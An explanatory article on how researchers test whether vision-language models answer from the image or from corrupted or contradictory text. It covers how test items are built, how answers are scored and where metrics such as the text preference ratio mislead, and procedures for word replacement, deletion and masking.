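# Testing whether vision-language models rely on the image or on corrupted text

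## What it means for an answer to rest on the image or on the text

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and draft reports on medical scans. The image often comes with text about it, such as a caption, an annotation, a radiologist's report or the transcript of a video. This text is called the context, and it can be wrong. The model's answer may rest on the image, on the context or on neither. To find out which, researchers corrupt one source by a measured amount, called the noise level, and observe how the answers change. For instance, they may replace a fifth of the caption's words with random ones or add noise to the image.

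Suppose a photograph of a red bus has the caption "A blue bus waits at the stop", and the question is "What colour is the bus?" A person who saw both the photograph and the caption would say red, and might add that the caption was wrong. A model can answer red or blue, depending on how it processes its input.

### How the image and the text reach the model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Inside the model, each token is a vector, or list of numbers. To let the model take images, engineers add a vision encoder and a connector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes the usual design. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between patches so that each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. The connector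 then converts these vectors to the size the language model uses for tokens.

Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches (64 by 64), then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The Qwen3-VL models instead use a small trained network to merge each two-by-two block of features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

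From there on the language model handles the picture much as it handles words. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL the patch vectors simply take their place in the input like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, and *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports, calls them "visual words". Some other designs keep the image vectors apart and let the language model consult them through extra layers. In both cases the model computes the same kind of quantity, which for the bus looks like this:

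P(next word | image, caption, question, words so far)

This expression gives the image no priority over the caption. The photograph may supply 256 tokens and the caption fewer than ten, but these counts don't determine which one the model relies on when the two conflict. That depends on what the model learned in training, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Four sources of one answer

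An answer to the bus question can come from the image, the context, the language prior or chance. The image answer (red) is the one that the image alone supports, and the text answer (blue) is the one that the context alone supports. The language prior is the answer a model tends to give from the question alone. A model trained on a lot of English writing about London might well tend to answer red. With four colours to choose from, a random guess is right one time in four.

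The prior can be strong. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what the boy wrote, most mainstream models gave 114, the arithmetically correct answer.

Suppose that a model's prior for buses really is red. Three versions of the bus item then look like this:

| Photograph | Caption | Image answer | Text answer | Prior | Where an answer of "red" could come from |
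|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | "A red bus" | red | red | red | image, context, prior or chance |
| Red bus | "A blue bus" | red | blue | red | image, prior or chance |
| Green bus | "A blue bus" | green | blue | red | prior or chance |

With a clean photograph and a true caption, the image, the caption and the model's prior all lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. If a false caption says blue and the model answers "red", it has not followed the caption, but it could still have ignored the photograph and answered from its prior. The three sources each lead to a different answer only with the green bus, and even then a single answer could be a lucky guess.

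Treating an answer as having one source is also a simplification. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) treats the answer as a combination of evidence from the image, evidence from the text and prior belief, with a bias attached to each kind of input. Without the biases, combining them means multiplying odds. For example, if the prior favours red over blue by 2 to 1, the photograph favours red by 20 to 1, and the caption favours blue by 50 to 1 (invented numbers), the odds for red are 2 × 20 / 50 = 0.8, so the model leans slightly towards blue. If the caption is then corrupted until it favours blue by only 5 to 1, the odds become 8 to 1 for red. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds preference, because the contributions then add instead of multiplying.

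An answer therefore rests on the image to the extent that changing the image, with everything else fixed, changes the answer or how strongly the model favours it. The definition includes strength because the image can contribute without changing the answer. For example, if the caption is true and favours red by 50 to 1, the combined odds for red are 2,000 to 1 with the photograph and 100 to 1 without it. The answer is red in both cases, so an unchanged answer when the image and caption agree doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

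### Why high accuracy settles so little

The same problem affects whole benchmarks. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four frontier models on six widely used visual benchmarks with the images removed and without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would earn 25.92%, proprietary models scored 51.47% without the visual evidence. The most extreme case is probably in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), where Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on one five-option task with a fixed layout.

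*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that early question-answering datasets contained many questions a model could answer correctly from the language prior, and that researchers built rebalanced versions in 2017 and 2018 to address this. The problem returned with newer benchmarks.

In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), however, all the tested models fell to near chance without the image. This result probably differs from that of Asadi and colleagues largely because the two groups used different questions. *GeoPID* (2026) sorted 100 questions about diagrams by whether the text was enough to answer them. With a blank image, models scored 89.1% on the questions where the text was enough and 29.2% on those that needed the picture, where chance is 25%. A benchmark's no-image score therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions can be answered from the text alone.

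A model can answer questions about a chest X-ray correctly without seeing it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, ahead of two models that also received the X-ray (47.9% and 46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%, and the text-only model scored 91.8%.

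One remedy is to remove questions that a model can answer without the image, but the filtering has to be done separately for each model because models have different priors. Ma and colleagues found that models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, and that models got over 15% of items right without the image on benchmarks designed to set the image against the prior. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. Others came from questions that hinted that the answer was unusual ("what is unusual in this image?") or from items where the supposedly odd answer was the one the model's prior favored. Ma and colleagues therefore ask each model the question without the image first, and keep only the items it gets wrong. On those items, GPT-5.5, the best of 24 models, still gave its no-image answer 26% of the time when shown the image.

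### An early attempt to sort the errors

If correct answers don't show whether a model relied on the image or the text, wrong answers may. *HALLUSIONBENCH*, a 2024 benchmark by Guan, Liu and colleagues, takes this approach with 1,129 questions on 346 images, 181 of which people edited by hand. A hallucination is generally output that the image and other supplied evidence do not support. The benchmark separates language hallucination, in which the model draws a conclusion from what it learned in training without relevant visual input, from visual illusion, in which it misreads the image.

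The benchmark separates language hallucination from visual illusion with control pairs, which put the same question to an original image and an edited one (or, for questions about general knowledge, to no image and then to an image). One pair asks whether the angles of a pictured triangle add up to 180 degrees, which they don't in the edited image. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, answered yes to both and cited the rule about triangles. A right answer on the original followed by the same answer on the edited image counts as language hallucination. Most other errors on questions with an image count as visual illusion, and unclear cases go into a mixed category. When people marked the answers, GPT-4V got both halves of a pair right 31.42% of the time, compared with 15.60% for random guessing. About 22% of its failures were classed as language hallucination and 46% as visual illusion.

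The distinction is still in use, and *DreamRealm* (2026) still scores models on all 1,129 questions. The rules for sorting failures are less reliable. They can't separate a model that missed the edit from one that detected it but followed the textbook rule, because both give the same pair of answers. They also have no category for guessing. The original Qwen-VL got 5.93% of question pairs right, well below random, yet the rules classify 88% of its failures as visual illusion, which seems to overstate how much it used the image. Because the questions come without a caption, the scheme also doesn't cover the blue bus case, where the wrong answer comes from supplied text rather than from memory or a misreading of the photograph.

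### Three places where noise can enter

To study that case, researchers have to corrupt text, and "noisy text" can mean three quite different things.

A tester can put the noise in the context by replacing or deleting random words in the bus caption, or by writing a fluent caption with the wrong colour (contradictory text). The photograph stays the same. If the model's answers change, that is some evidence of how much it relied on the text.

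The noise can also be in words printed inside the image, such as the destination board on the bus or the boy's 110. People read these words as text, but the model receives them as pixels through the vision encoder, so blurring the photograph damages them and scrambling the caption does not. A model that reads "BLUE LINE" on the side of the bus and answers "blue" has relied on the image, though on the wrong part of it.

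Finally, the noise can be in the reference annotation, the answer key that researchers use to mark the answers. The model's input doesn't change. If the key lists the red bus as blue, a model that correctly answers "red" is marked wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and researchers flip a random share *e* of the key. Its measured accuracy becomes 0.9 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × *e*, which is 82% at *e* = 10% and 50% at *e* = 50%. On a graph, this looks like a model breaking down under noise, but the drop comes entirely from errors in the key, because the model's answers haven't changed.

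Real errors in answer keys are worse than random flips because they favour some models. POPE is a popular hallucination benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the image. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked POPE's labels by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. They also dropped ambiguous cases. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B, which often answers "yes", fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1 score (POPE's main metric), while InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second.

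The captions and the answer key are easy to confuse because the same dataset file may supply both. Anyone who corrupts "the annotations" should check whether the code used the corrupted captions, the corrupted key, or both. If it used both, the score has no clear interpretation.

### Three questions that people run together

The most basic question is whether a model uses the image at all. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by replacing the radiograph with another patient's and keeping the question the same. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" regardless of the image. Four systems, one of them an image-only classifier, changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label, and far fewer when it had the same label. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% when the label was opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, so it reacted to the swap without following what the radiographs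 showed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that stops naming an object once the image is perturbed is sensitive to the image but may still have identified the object wrongly.

If a model can use both the image and the text, a separate question is which it follows when they disagree. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports a "blind faith in text", with many models favouring the text over the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found more mixed results. It paired images with false captions, including ones that gave the wrong colour for a bird, much like the bus example, and asked four models to report either the image or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had much more trouble reporting the caption, so they were biased towards the image. Qwen2.5-VL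 favoured the caption on two of the five datasets and was otherwise fairly balanced. Whether these models favour text may depend on the model, the dataset and how the question is asked.

Models also hallucinate on unaltered inputs. In the standard evaluation reported in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 14.0% of questions about whether an object exists and on 28.6% of questions about attributes, which presumably include a bus's colour.

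A model that ignores images will do badly on this last measure whenever the prior is wrong. Otherwise the link is loose, since a model could identify colours almost perfectly from a bare photograph and still follow every false caption. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) defines a hallucination as content that the image does not support or that contradicts the image. By that definition, "blue" is a hallucination. If the caption also counts as evidence, "blue" is not a hallucination, because the caption supports it, even though the caption is false. The definition that counts the caption as evidence seems better suited to tests with corrupted text, because repeating a falsehood from a caption and inventing one without a caption could easily have different causes.

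## Building test items and scoring the answers

To test whether a model follows the image or the text, a researcher needs items where the two support different answers, both known in advance. *Words or Vision*, a 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, is a good example because it builds many such items. It also introduces the text preference ratio, a score that is easy to misread.

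### Writing the texts

Deng and colleagues took 5,500 questions from four tasks: 1,000 about everyday photographs (from a dataset called VQAv2), 1,000 about scanned documents (DocVQA), 1,000 maths problems with figures (MathVista) and 2,500 that ask which brand a webpage belongs to. They paired each question with three alternative texts, which makes 16,500 test items. For example, one VQAv2 question asks which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the correct answer is pepper. Its three texts are:

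- **Matching:** "The pizza has green pepper slices on one of its sections."
- **Contradictory:** the same sentence with "broccoli florets" in place of "pepper slices".
- **Irrelevant:** a Wikipedia passage about the schooling of a man from Kentucky.

The paper calls the contradictory condition "corruption", although outside the webpage task the text is fluent but false rather than randomly garbled.

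GPT-4o wrote the matching and contradictory texts for the first three tasks. It received the image, the question and the correct answer, with instructions to write one true and one false description. Each description had to contain enough information to answer the question without the image, and the two had to have a similar sentence structure. The similar structure keeps length and style roughly constant, so a difference between a model's scores on the two texts mostly reflects their content.

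The irrelevant passages don't have this control. They are a paragraph long, while the other texts are a single sentence, so any harm they do could come from their length. A random passage is also easy to dismiss. When Deng and colleagues picked passages that shared words with the question, models followed the text more often, even though these passages didn't help answer it either.

The test needs matching text to detect models that ignore all supplied text. Such a model scores the same with a false or irrelevant caption as with no caption, so a test with only those two kinds of caption would rate it as perfect. Yet it would be useless for reading a scan alongside a good report. Matching text makes this failure measurable because the model's accuracy doesn't rise even when the caption gives the answer.

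Training a model to resist contradictory text can also make it use correct text less. This happened to some extent when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, on 1,000 examples that included all three kinds of text. Its accuracy on VQAv2 with contradictory text rose from 50.79% to 82.72%. But before the training, matching text had raised its accuracy by about 7 points over the image alone (from 85.51% to 92.76%), and afterwards by only about 3 (from 84.18% to 87.01%).

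### Checking the texts without the image

Some texts will be faulty. A "true" description can leave out the answer, and a "false" one can be too vague to contradict it. Testers can look for these faults by giving a model the question and the text without the image. In this test on VQAv2, GPT-4o answered 90.07% of questions correctly with matching text, 17.59% with contradictory text and 18.67% with irrelevant text. With the image and no text, it scored 78.39%.

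Judging by the first number, about nine in ten matching texts seem to supply the answer. The second should ideally be close to zero, because a model that follows a false description should answer incorrectly. Some of the 17.59% probably comes from descriptions that don't rule out the right answer, and some from GPT-4o using its prior instead of the text. With irrelevant text, a model can rely only on its prior, and it may decline to answer. Molmo-7B-D, another open model, got 35.40% in this condition, perhaps because it guesses more often than GPT-4o. So a model could answer about a third of these questions correctly without the image or helpful text.

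*Words or Vision* reports this check as averages, but a researcher can also apply it to each item. An item passes if a model answers correctly when given only the matching text and gives the intended wrong answer when given only the contradictory text. GPT-4o wrote the texts and may interpret them more easily than other models do, so a different model should probably do the checking.

People can check the texts too. For *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) built 230 items in which a chart and a written report support different answers to the same question. Two of them independently reviewed every item, but a later audit found one report that did not support its intended answer, which left 229 items.

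### Removing questions that don't need the image

Even if all the texts are sound, the question itself may give the answer away. The best approach here is probably to ask people. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, did this for 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks (ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench). Their procedure had three steps:

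1. Three people answered the full item, and the researchers kept it only if a majority was right. This removes questions that are broken or too hard.
2. Five people saw the image and the answer options but not the question. Another five saw the question and the options but not the image. Nobody saw the same item in both forms.
3. If at least three of the five were right, the researchers counted that source as sufficient.

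This sorts the items into four groups. The "text" here is the question and its options, with no caption:

| Image and options sufficient? | Question and options sufficient? | Label | Example from SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Redundant | Which object has a green blanket on its back? (horse) |
| No | Yes | Textual-dominant | What colour is the sidewalk? (gray) |
| Yes | No | Visual-dominant | What type of shoes is the man wearing? |
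| No | No | Synergistic | What colour is the chair next to the blue couch? |

The visual-dominant and synergistic items are the ones to keep for a test with corrupted captions, because people can't answer them from the question alone. The sidewalk item would be a bad choice because a model could answer "gray" from either the picture or its prior.

Guessing alone can satisfy the majority rule. If five people guess independently among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, this happens half the time, and some ScienceQA items have only two. A stricter threshold would help for these. The judgments are also less consistent when the image or question is missing. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.76 for the full items, 0.63 without the image and 0.56 without the question.

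A human screen also can't replace the per-model screen that Ma and colleagues use, in which each model first answers without the image. For example, anyone who knows some biochemistry can answer "the Krebs cycle" to an MMMU question about which pathway produces oxaloacetate without looking at the picture. A model may have learned many such facts that the annotators don't know. Conversely, a model's failures may reflect its own weaknesses rather than what the question requires. When Zhang and colleagues sorted items directly by which inputs a pool of 14 models needed, the result agreed with the human labels only 41.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. It seems best to use the human screen to choose the questions and the per-model screen to find out which of them a particular model can answer without the image.

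The choice of false answer should also depend on the screen. If the model's answer without the image is "gray", the caption shouldn't use "gray", because the caption and the prior would then favor the same answer.

### Three scores for the same answers

Deng and colleagues score the answers in several ways. Three of the scores matter most for contradictory text:

accuracy under corruption = correct answers with contradictory text / all items

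normalized accuracy = accuracy under corruption / accuracy with the image and no text

text preference ratio = T / (T + I)

T is the number of responses that match the text answer, and I is the number that match the image answer, counting only items where those two answers differ. These are the results on VQAv2 for five of the ten models, all of which date from 2024:

| Model | Image, no text (%) | Matching text (%) | Contradictory text (%) | Normalized accuracy (%) | Text preference ratio (%) |
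|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 77.85 | 68.17 | 101.9 | 9.58 |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 89.27 | 70.75 | 90.3 | 27.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 92.76 | 50.79 | 59.4 | 29.22 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33 | 88.57 | 49.29 | 64.6 | 59.40 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 92.32 | 28.69 | 36.1 | 85.52 |

The effect varies widely between models. A single false sentence reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by almost two thirds, but didn't reduce Claude Sonnet's at all. Open models generally did worse than the larger proprietary ones, even though several of them were better at the ordinary task. The effect also depends on the task. On the maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.90% to 41.20%, and even Claude Sonnet's fell from 56.30% to 49.30%. Models may rely more on the description when they can't interpret the figure with confidence.

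Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they train on far more text than paired images and text. They support this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on a model's error with images, which rises with the share of text-only training data. But a rising upper bound doesn't show that the error itself rises, so the theorem makes the explanation plausible without establishing it. Barua and colleagues argue that models follow the text mostly because it is stronger evidence, since it states the answer outright.

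Normalized accuracy adjusts for differences in models' baseline accuracy, but it can make weak models look robust. A model that picks at random among four options scores 25% with or without a false caption, so its normalized accuracy is 100%. Claude Sonnet's 101.9% is also odd, because a false caption shouldn't help. It scored higher with irrelevant text too (70.89%), so the caption's content probably isn't the reason. Perhaps the extra text changed how the model phrased its answers, and the marking accepted more of them.

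### Where Qwen2-VL-7B's answers went

The text preference ratio alone doesn't show how well a model resists false text. Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o had similar ratios, 29.22% and 27.09%, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost fewer than 8. Molmo-7B-D had twice the ratio of Qwen2-VL-7B but ended up at nearly the same accuracy.

The text preference ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither the image nor the text. The paper shows the share of these "other" answers only in a chart, but its tables give enough data to calculate a minimum. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 34.72 points, so the false text must have made it stop giving the image answer on at least 34.72% of the items. If it had switched to the text answer every time, its text preference ratio would be at least 34.72%. The reported ratio is lower, so some answers must have matched neither source. Both numbers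 are possible only if these answers made up at least about 8% of all items.

The real share could be much larger. Suppose that every item counts towards the ratio and that the image answers the model kept were exactly its correct ones. Then:

I = 50.79%

T = 50.79% × 29.22 / 70.78 ≈ 21%

other = 100% − 50.79% − 21% ≈ 28%

The "other" answers could be refusals, or a third vegetable that appears in neither the photograph nor the caption. Deng and colleagues found that "other" answers were common when a model had low confidence in both sources. Some could also be differences in wording, because the comparison requires an exact match. If the model answered "broccoli" from the text alone and "broccoli florets" when it also had the image, the second answer would count as "other" although it clearly came from the caption. The ratio would then understate how much the model followed the text.

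Another problem with the ratio is that different models are scored on different items. Deng and colleagues define the image answer as whatever the model answers from the image alone, right or wrong, and the text answer as whatever it answers from the text alone. An item counts only if the two answers differ, which depends on the model.

The effect is easiest to see with matching text. Suppose two hypothetical models are both right 95% of the time from the text alone, while from the image alone model A is right 95% of the time and model B 60%. If neither model gets the same item wrong from both sources, model A's two answers differ on 10% of the items, and the text is right in half of those. Model B's answers differ on 45% of the items, and the text is right in 40 out of every 45. If both models always chose the correct source, the text preference ratio would be 50% for A and 89% for B. B's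 higher ratio would then reflect its lower accuracy on images rather than uncritical reliance on text.

Comparisons between conditions have the same weakness, because each condition's ratio comes from a different set of questions. Deng and colleagues note that Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was higher with contradictory text (29%) than with matching text (13%), and take this as a sign that the model can't tell good text from bad. But with matching text, the questions counted should mostly be ones the model got wrong with one of the two sources, while contradictory text makes the answers differ on most questions, so most are counted.

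A better procedure is to fix the image answer and the text answer in advance, score every model on the same items, and report the shares of responses that match the image answer, the text answer and neither. Ghosh and colleagues come close. They fix both answers beforehand and report how many responses match neither, but they exclude those responses when estimating a model's preference. Barua and colleagues reused 2,000 of Deng and colleagues' items and had Gemini 3 Flash extract a single answer from each contradictory text, so every model is scored against the same text answer.

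Another option is the log-odds preference, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two candidate answers. It gives a number for every item, including those where the written answer matches neither source, but it does not show whether the model would give either answer. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic problems, the candidate with the higher score (averaged per token) agreed with the written answer in 75.4% of the 26,893 trials where the written answer matched one source. The method also requires the model's token probabilities. The two frontier models in the study, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, did not provide these in the necessary form, so researchers who test such models have to count written answers instead.

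### Which source the prompt makes authoritative

Following the text is an error only if the prompt or the task makes the image authoritative, and none of these scores measures that. For example, a photograph might show a company's red bus, with a caption saying that the company repainted it blue after the photograph was taken. If the question asks what colour the bus is now, "blue" is the right answer.

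Deng and colleagues' pizza question makes it fairly clear that the image should decide the answer, since it asks what is on a particular pizza and the photograph shows it. They also warn the model, in a sentence before the text, that the text may contain errors. Ghosh and colleagues' chart prompt instead describes "two conflicting evidence sources" with "neither source privileged". A model that follows the written report under this prompt hasn't made a mistake, so its score measures a preference. A prompt should therefore name the image as the source to trust if the test is meant to measure an error rate, but not if it is meant to measure which source the model follows by default.

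The webpage task in *Words or Vision* has the most explicit instruction about which input to rely on. Phishing sites imitate well-known brands, so a detector can catch them by identifying the brand and checking whether the web address is really that brand's. The model receives a screenshot and the text of the page's HTML. The prompt calls the screenshot the primary information and the text an additional reference, and warns of noise and adversarial attacks. In the contradictory condition, the researchers add a phrase with a made-up brand name to the HTML text, such as "The official webpage of MobrisPremier".

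With this prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B fell only slightly, from 89.68% to 86.48%, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did not fall at all. Molmo-7B-D dropped from 87.44% to 41.44%, so a clear instruction doesn't always work. It's also hard to know how much the instruction helped the other models, because in the paper's example the false name comes before the page's genuine text, which still mentions Adobe several times. The right answer is therefore in both the image and the text, unlike in the pizza case.

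Irrelevant text was more harmful here than the fake brand. Replacing the HTML text with random Wikipedia sentences lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score to 70.16% and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's from 78.60% to 16.28%. This may be because the prompt requires a brand name even when the model is uncertain, and Wikipedia passages contain many names.

Deng and colleagues also tested instructions by adding "Please focus on the image to answer the question" or the same sentence with "text". For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average text preference ratio was 16.8% when the instruction favoured the text and 14.2% when it favoured the image. This average covers all three kinds of text, including the irrelevant passages, which the model hardly ever followed anyway. With contradictory text alone, the image instruction lowered the ratio from 29.22% to 27.01% and raised accuracy from 50.79% to 54.78%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose a little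 more on VQAv2, from 28.69% to 34.27%, but stayed at about 10% on DocVQA.

Phi3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the image. A researcher should therefore keep the input order fixed or vary it evenly across items, and report both the order and the prompt wording.

### Training a model to switch sources

The small effect of instructions has at least two possible explanations. The models may be unable to get the answer from the image once a false caption is present, or they may be able to but follow the instructions poorly. Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding on Request*, trained models to use whichever source the user asks for, which helps distinguish these explanations.

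The tests used three small open models: Gemma-3-4B and two from 2026, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B. Without any instruction, the models had no consistent preference between image and text. Qwen3.5-4B chose the text answer 84% of the time on a benchmark of altered photographs and captions, but the image answer 70% of the time on another with simple shapes.

The researchers measure more than accuracy. Suppose a caption calls a purple frog green, and a model that has been told to use the image answers "purple", which is correct. The researchers then make two separate edits. For the FLIP score, they change the frog in the image to orange, and the answer should change to "orange". For the STAY score, they change only the caption, and the answer should remain "purple". To earn either score, the model must also have been right before the edit. Both edits keep the image and the caption in conflict.

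FLIP removes much of the ambiguity in a correct answer. A model that answers "purple" from its prior will answer "purple" again when the frog is orange, and fail. A model that picks at random among four answers gets a single question right 25% of the time but passes FLIP only about 6% of the time.

When the models had to follow the image, the averages over the three models and four benchmarks were:

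| Method | Correct (%) | FLIP (%) | STAY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 39.8 | 20.8 | 29.4 |
| Written instruction | 55.5 | 36.7 | 45.5 |
| One learned word | 80.0 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| LoRA | 91.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |

The written instruction asked, "According to the image (and only the image), what is the answer?" It helped more than Deng and colleagues' instruction did, but roughly a third of the answers that were correct at first did not change to match the altered image. The same kind of instruction worked much better for text, with 84.8% correct and a FLIP score of 78.4%.

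The learned word is a new entry in the model's vocabulary. Dassen and colleagues added one word for "use the image" and another for "use the text", and trained only the vectors that represent them, between 4,096 and 5,120 numbers in total. They trained on pairs of items before and after an edit to the requested source, and rewarded the model when the old answer became less likely and the new one more likely. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices throughout the model, did better still but needed at least 21.8 million trainable numbers. On colours, objects and other values that were not in the training data, LoRA's FLIP score fell to 70.6%, while the learned word's score hardly changed (65.7%).

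A single new vector raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.0% in an otherwise unchanged model, so these models can often get the answer from the image even when a plain instruction fails to make them use it. A poor score after "focus on the image" is therefore weak evidence that a model can't see the answer. The instruction doesn't explain every failure, though. On frames from news videos, Qwen3.5-4B with learned words had a FLIP score of only 20.2%, below the 25% that the researchers give as chance. Cropping each frame around the relevant part raised the score to 48.6% without further training, so part of the problem in busy scenes was evidently finding the right thing to look at.

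### Results on newer models

The table for VQAv2 describes models from 2024, and current ones may not be as easy to mislead. Claude Sonnet was already nearly immune on that task. The newer tests use other items and prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash still shift between a chart and a written report when one becomes hard to read, but their prompt was neutral, so this measures preference rather than error. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests conflicts between text and vision on 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Measuring how far the problem in *Words or Vision* has shrunk would require running the original items on current models, with fixed answers and a separate count of responses that match neither source.

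## Replacing and deleting words in the text given to the model

Word-level noise lets a tester measure how a model's reliance on text changes as the text gets worse, by repeating the test at several noise levels. A fluent false sentence added to a caption can't show this change because it is either present or absent. Random word replacement swaps words for others drawn from a vocabulary. Word deletion removes words without marking the gaps, while masking replaces each chosen word with a visible placeholder such as BLANK.

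### The procedure

Take the ten-word caption "A blue bus with no passengers waits at the stop". A procedure that other researchers can repeat goes like this:

1. Split the caption into words at the spaces. Counting a model's own tokens would make the noise level mean different things for different models, because models divide words differently.
2. Number the positions and shuffle the numbers once. At noise level *p*, alter the first *p* × *n* positions in the shuffled list, where *n* is the number of words, and round to a whole number.
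3. Choose replacement, deletion or masking.
4. For replacement, choose a vocabulary and draw one substitute for each position.
5. Fix the seed of the random number generator, save the damaged captions, and give the same ones to every model.
6. Log every change, with the old word, the new word and the position. Note whether the old word was answer-bearing, meaning that the text no longer gives the answer without it.

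Suppose the shuffled order is 7, 9, 2, 5, 10, 1, 3, 8, 6, 4. The caption then decays as follows:

| Noise level | Replacement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A blue bus with no passengers waits at the stop | A blue bus with no passengers waits at the stop |
| 20% | A blue bus with no passengers pencil at cloudy stop | A blue bus with no passengers at stop |
| 40% | A kitchen bus with ran passengers pencil at cloudy stop | A bus with passengers at stop |
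| 60% | Seven kitchen bus with ran passengers pencil at cloudy guitar | bus with passengers at |

At 40%, masking would give "A BLANK bus with BLANK passengers BLANK at BLANK stop".

The tester shuffles the positions only once, so a word that changes at 20% stays changed at every higher level, with the same substitute. This is nested noise, which Barua and colleagues also use. With a fresh shuffle at each level, "blue" might vanish at 20% and return at 40%, and a model could follow the caption more at the higher level simply because the word was back. The drawback is that a single shuffle affects every level. If "blue" comes first in the order, the caption loses it as soon as any words are changed, so it is worth repeating the whole procedure with several seeds, especially when there are few items.

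### Four possible results

Whether a change matters depends on the question. Suppose one question asks what colour the bus is and another asks whether there are passengers on it. The undamaged caption supports "blue" and "no". Changing a single word can then have four results:

| Result | By replacement | By deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "waits" becomes "pencil" | "the" disappears |
| Uninformative | "blue" becomes "kitchen" | "blue" disappears |
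| Accidentally contradictory | "blue" becomes "green" | does not happen with this caption |
| Reversed in meaning | "no" becomes "many" | "no" disappears |

Accidental contradictions are fairly rare. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) found in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* that about 3% of the words in a standard set of English image captions are colours. If a tester drew substitutes at random from the running text of such captions, a noise level of 20% would remove "blue" from about 200 of 1,000 captions like the one above, and put a colour in its place in only six or seven. Colours would replace "blue" somewhat more often if the substitutes came from a vocabulary without words like "the" and "at".

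Reversals are a bigger problem where captions contain negation. If the tester deletes each word independently with probability *p*, the chance that "no" disappears while "passengers" stays is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 16% at *p* = 0.2, 25% at *p* = 0.5 and 16% at *p* = 0.8. Suppose the photograph shows a full bus, so that the image answer is "yes" and the text answer is "no". Deleting "no" makes the caption support "yes" as well. A model that always follows the caption would then switch to the image answer and appear to have started using the photograph. The simplest solution is to leave out items whose answer depends on a negation, or to score them separately.

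### Choosing the operation and the positions

Deletion is the hardest kind of damage to notice. "A bus with passengers at stop" could pass for a headline, while inserting random words produces obviously broken text, such as "A kitchen bus with ran passengers pencil at cloudy stop". Deletion also shortens the text, so a change in the model's answers could come from the length. Replacement keeps the number of words the same but adds content that may distract the model.

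Masking keeps the text the same length and adds no false information, but it reveals exactly where words are missing and often what kind of words they were. Some models may also treat a placeholder as a word to guess. For example, *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) trained models to restore masked words with the image available.

A tester can also replace whole sentences with neutral ones. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this to image descriptions, using sentences that would suit almost any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The text stays fluent, and comparing this method with deletion helps separate the effect of losing content from the effect of moving later words forward. The paper acknowledges that the neutral sentences arguably still contain some information, but filler such as blank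 spaces would no longer resemble natural language.

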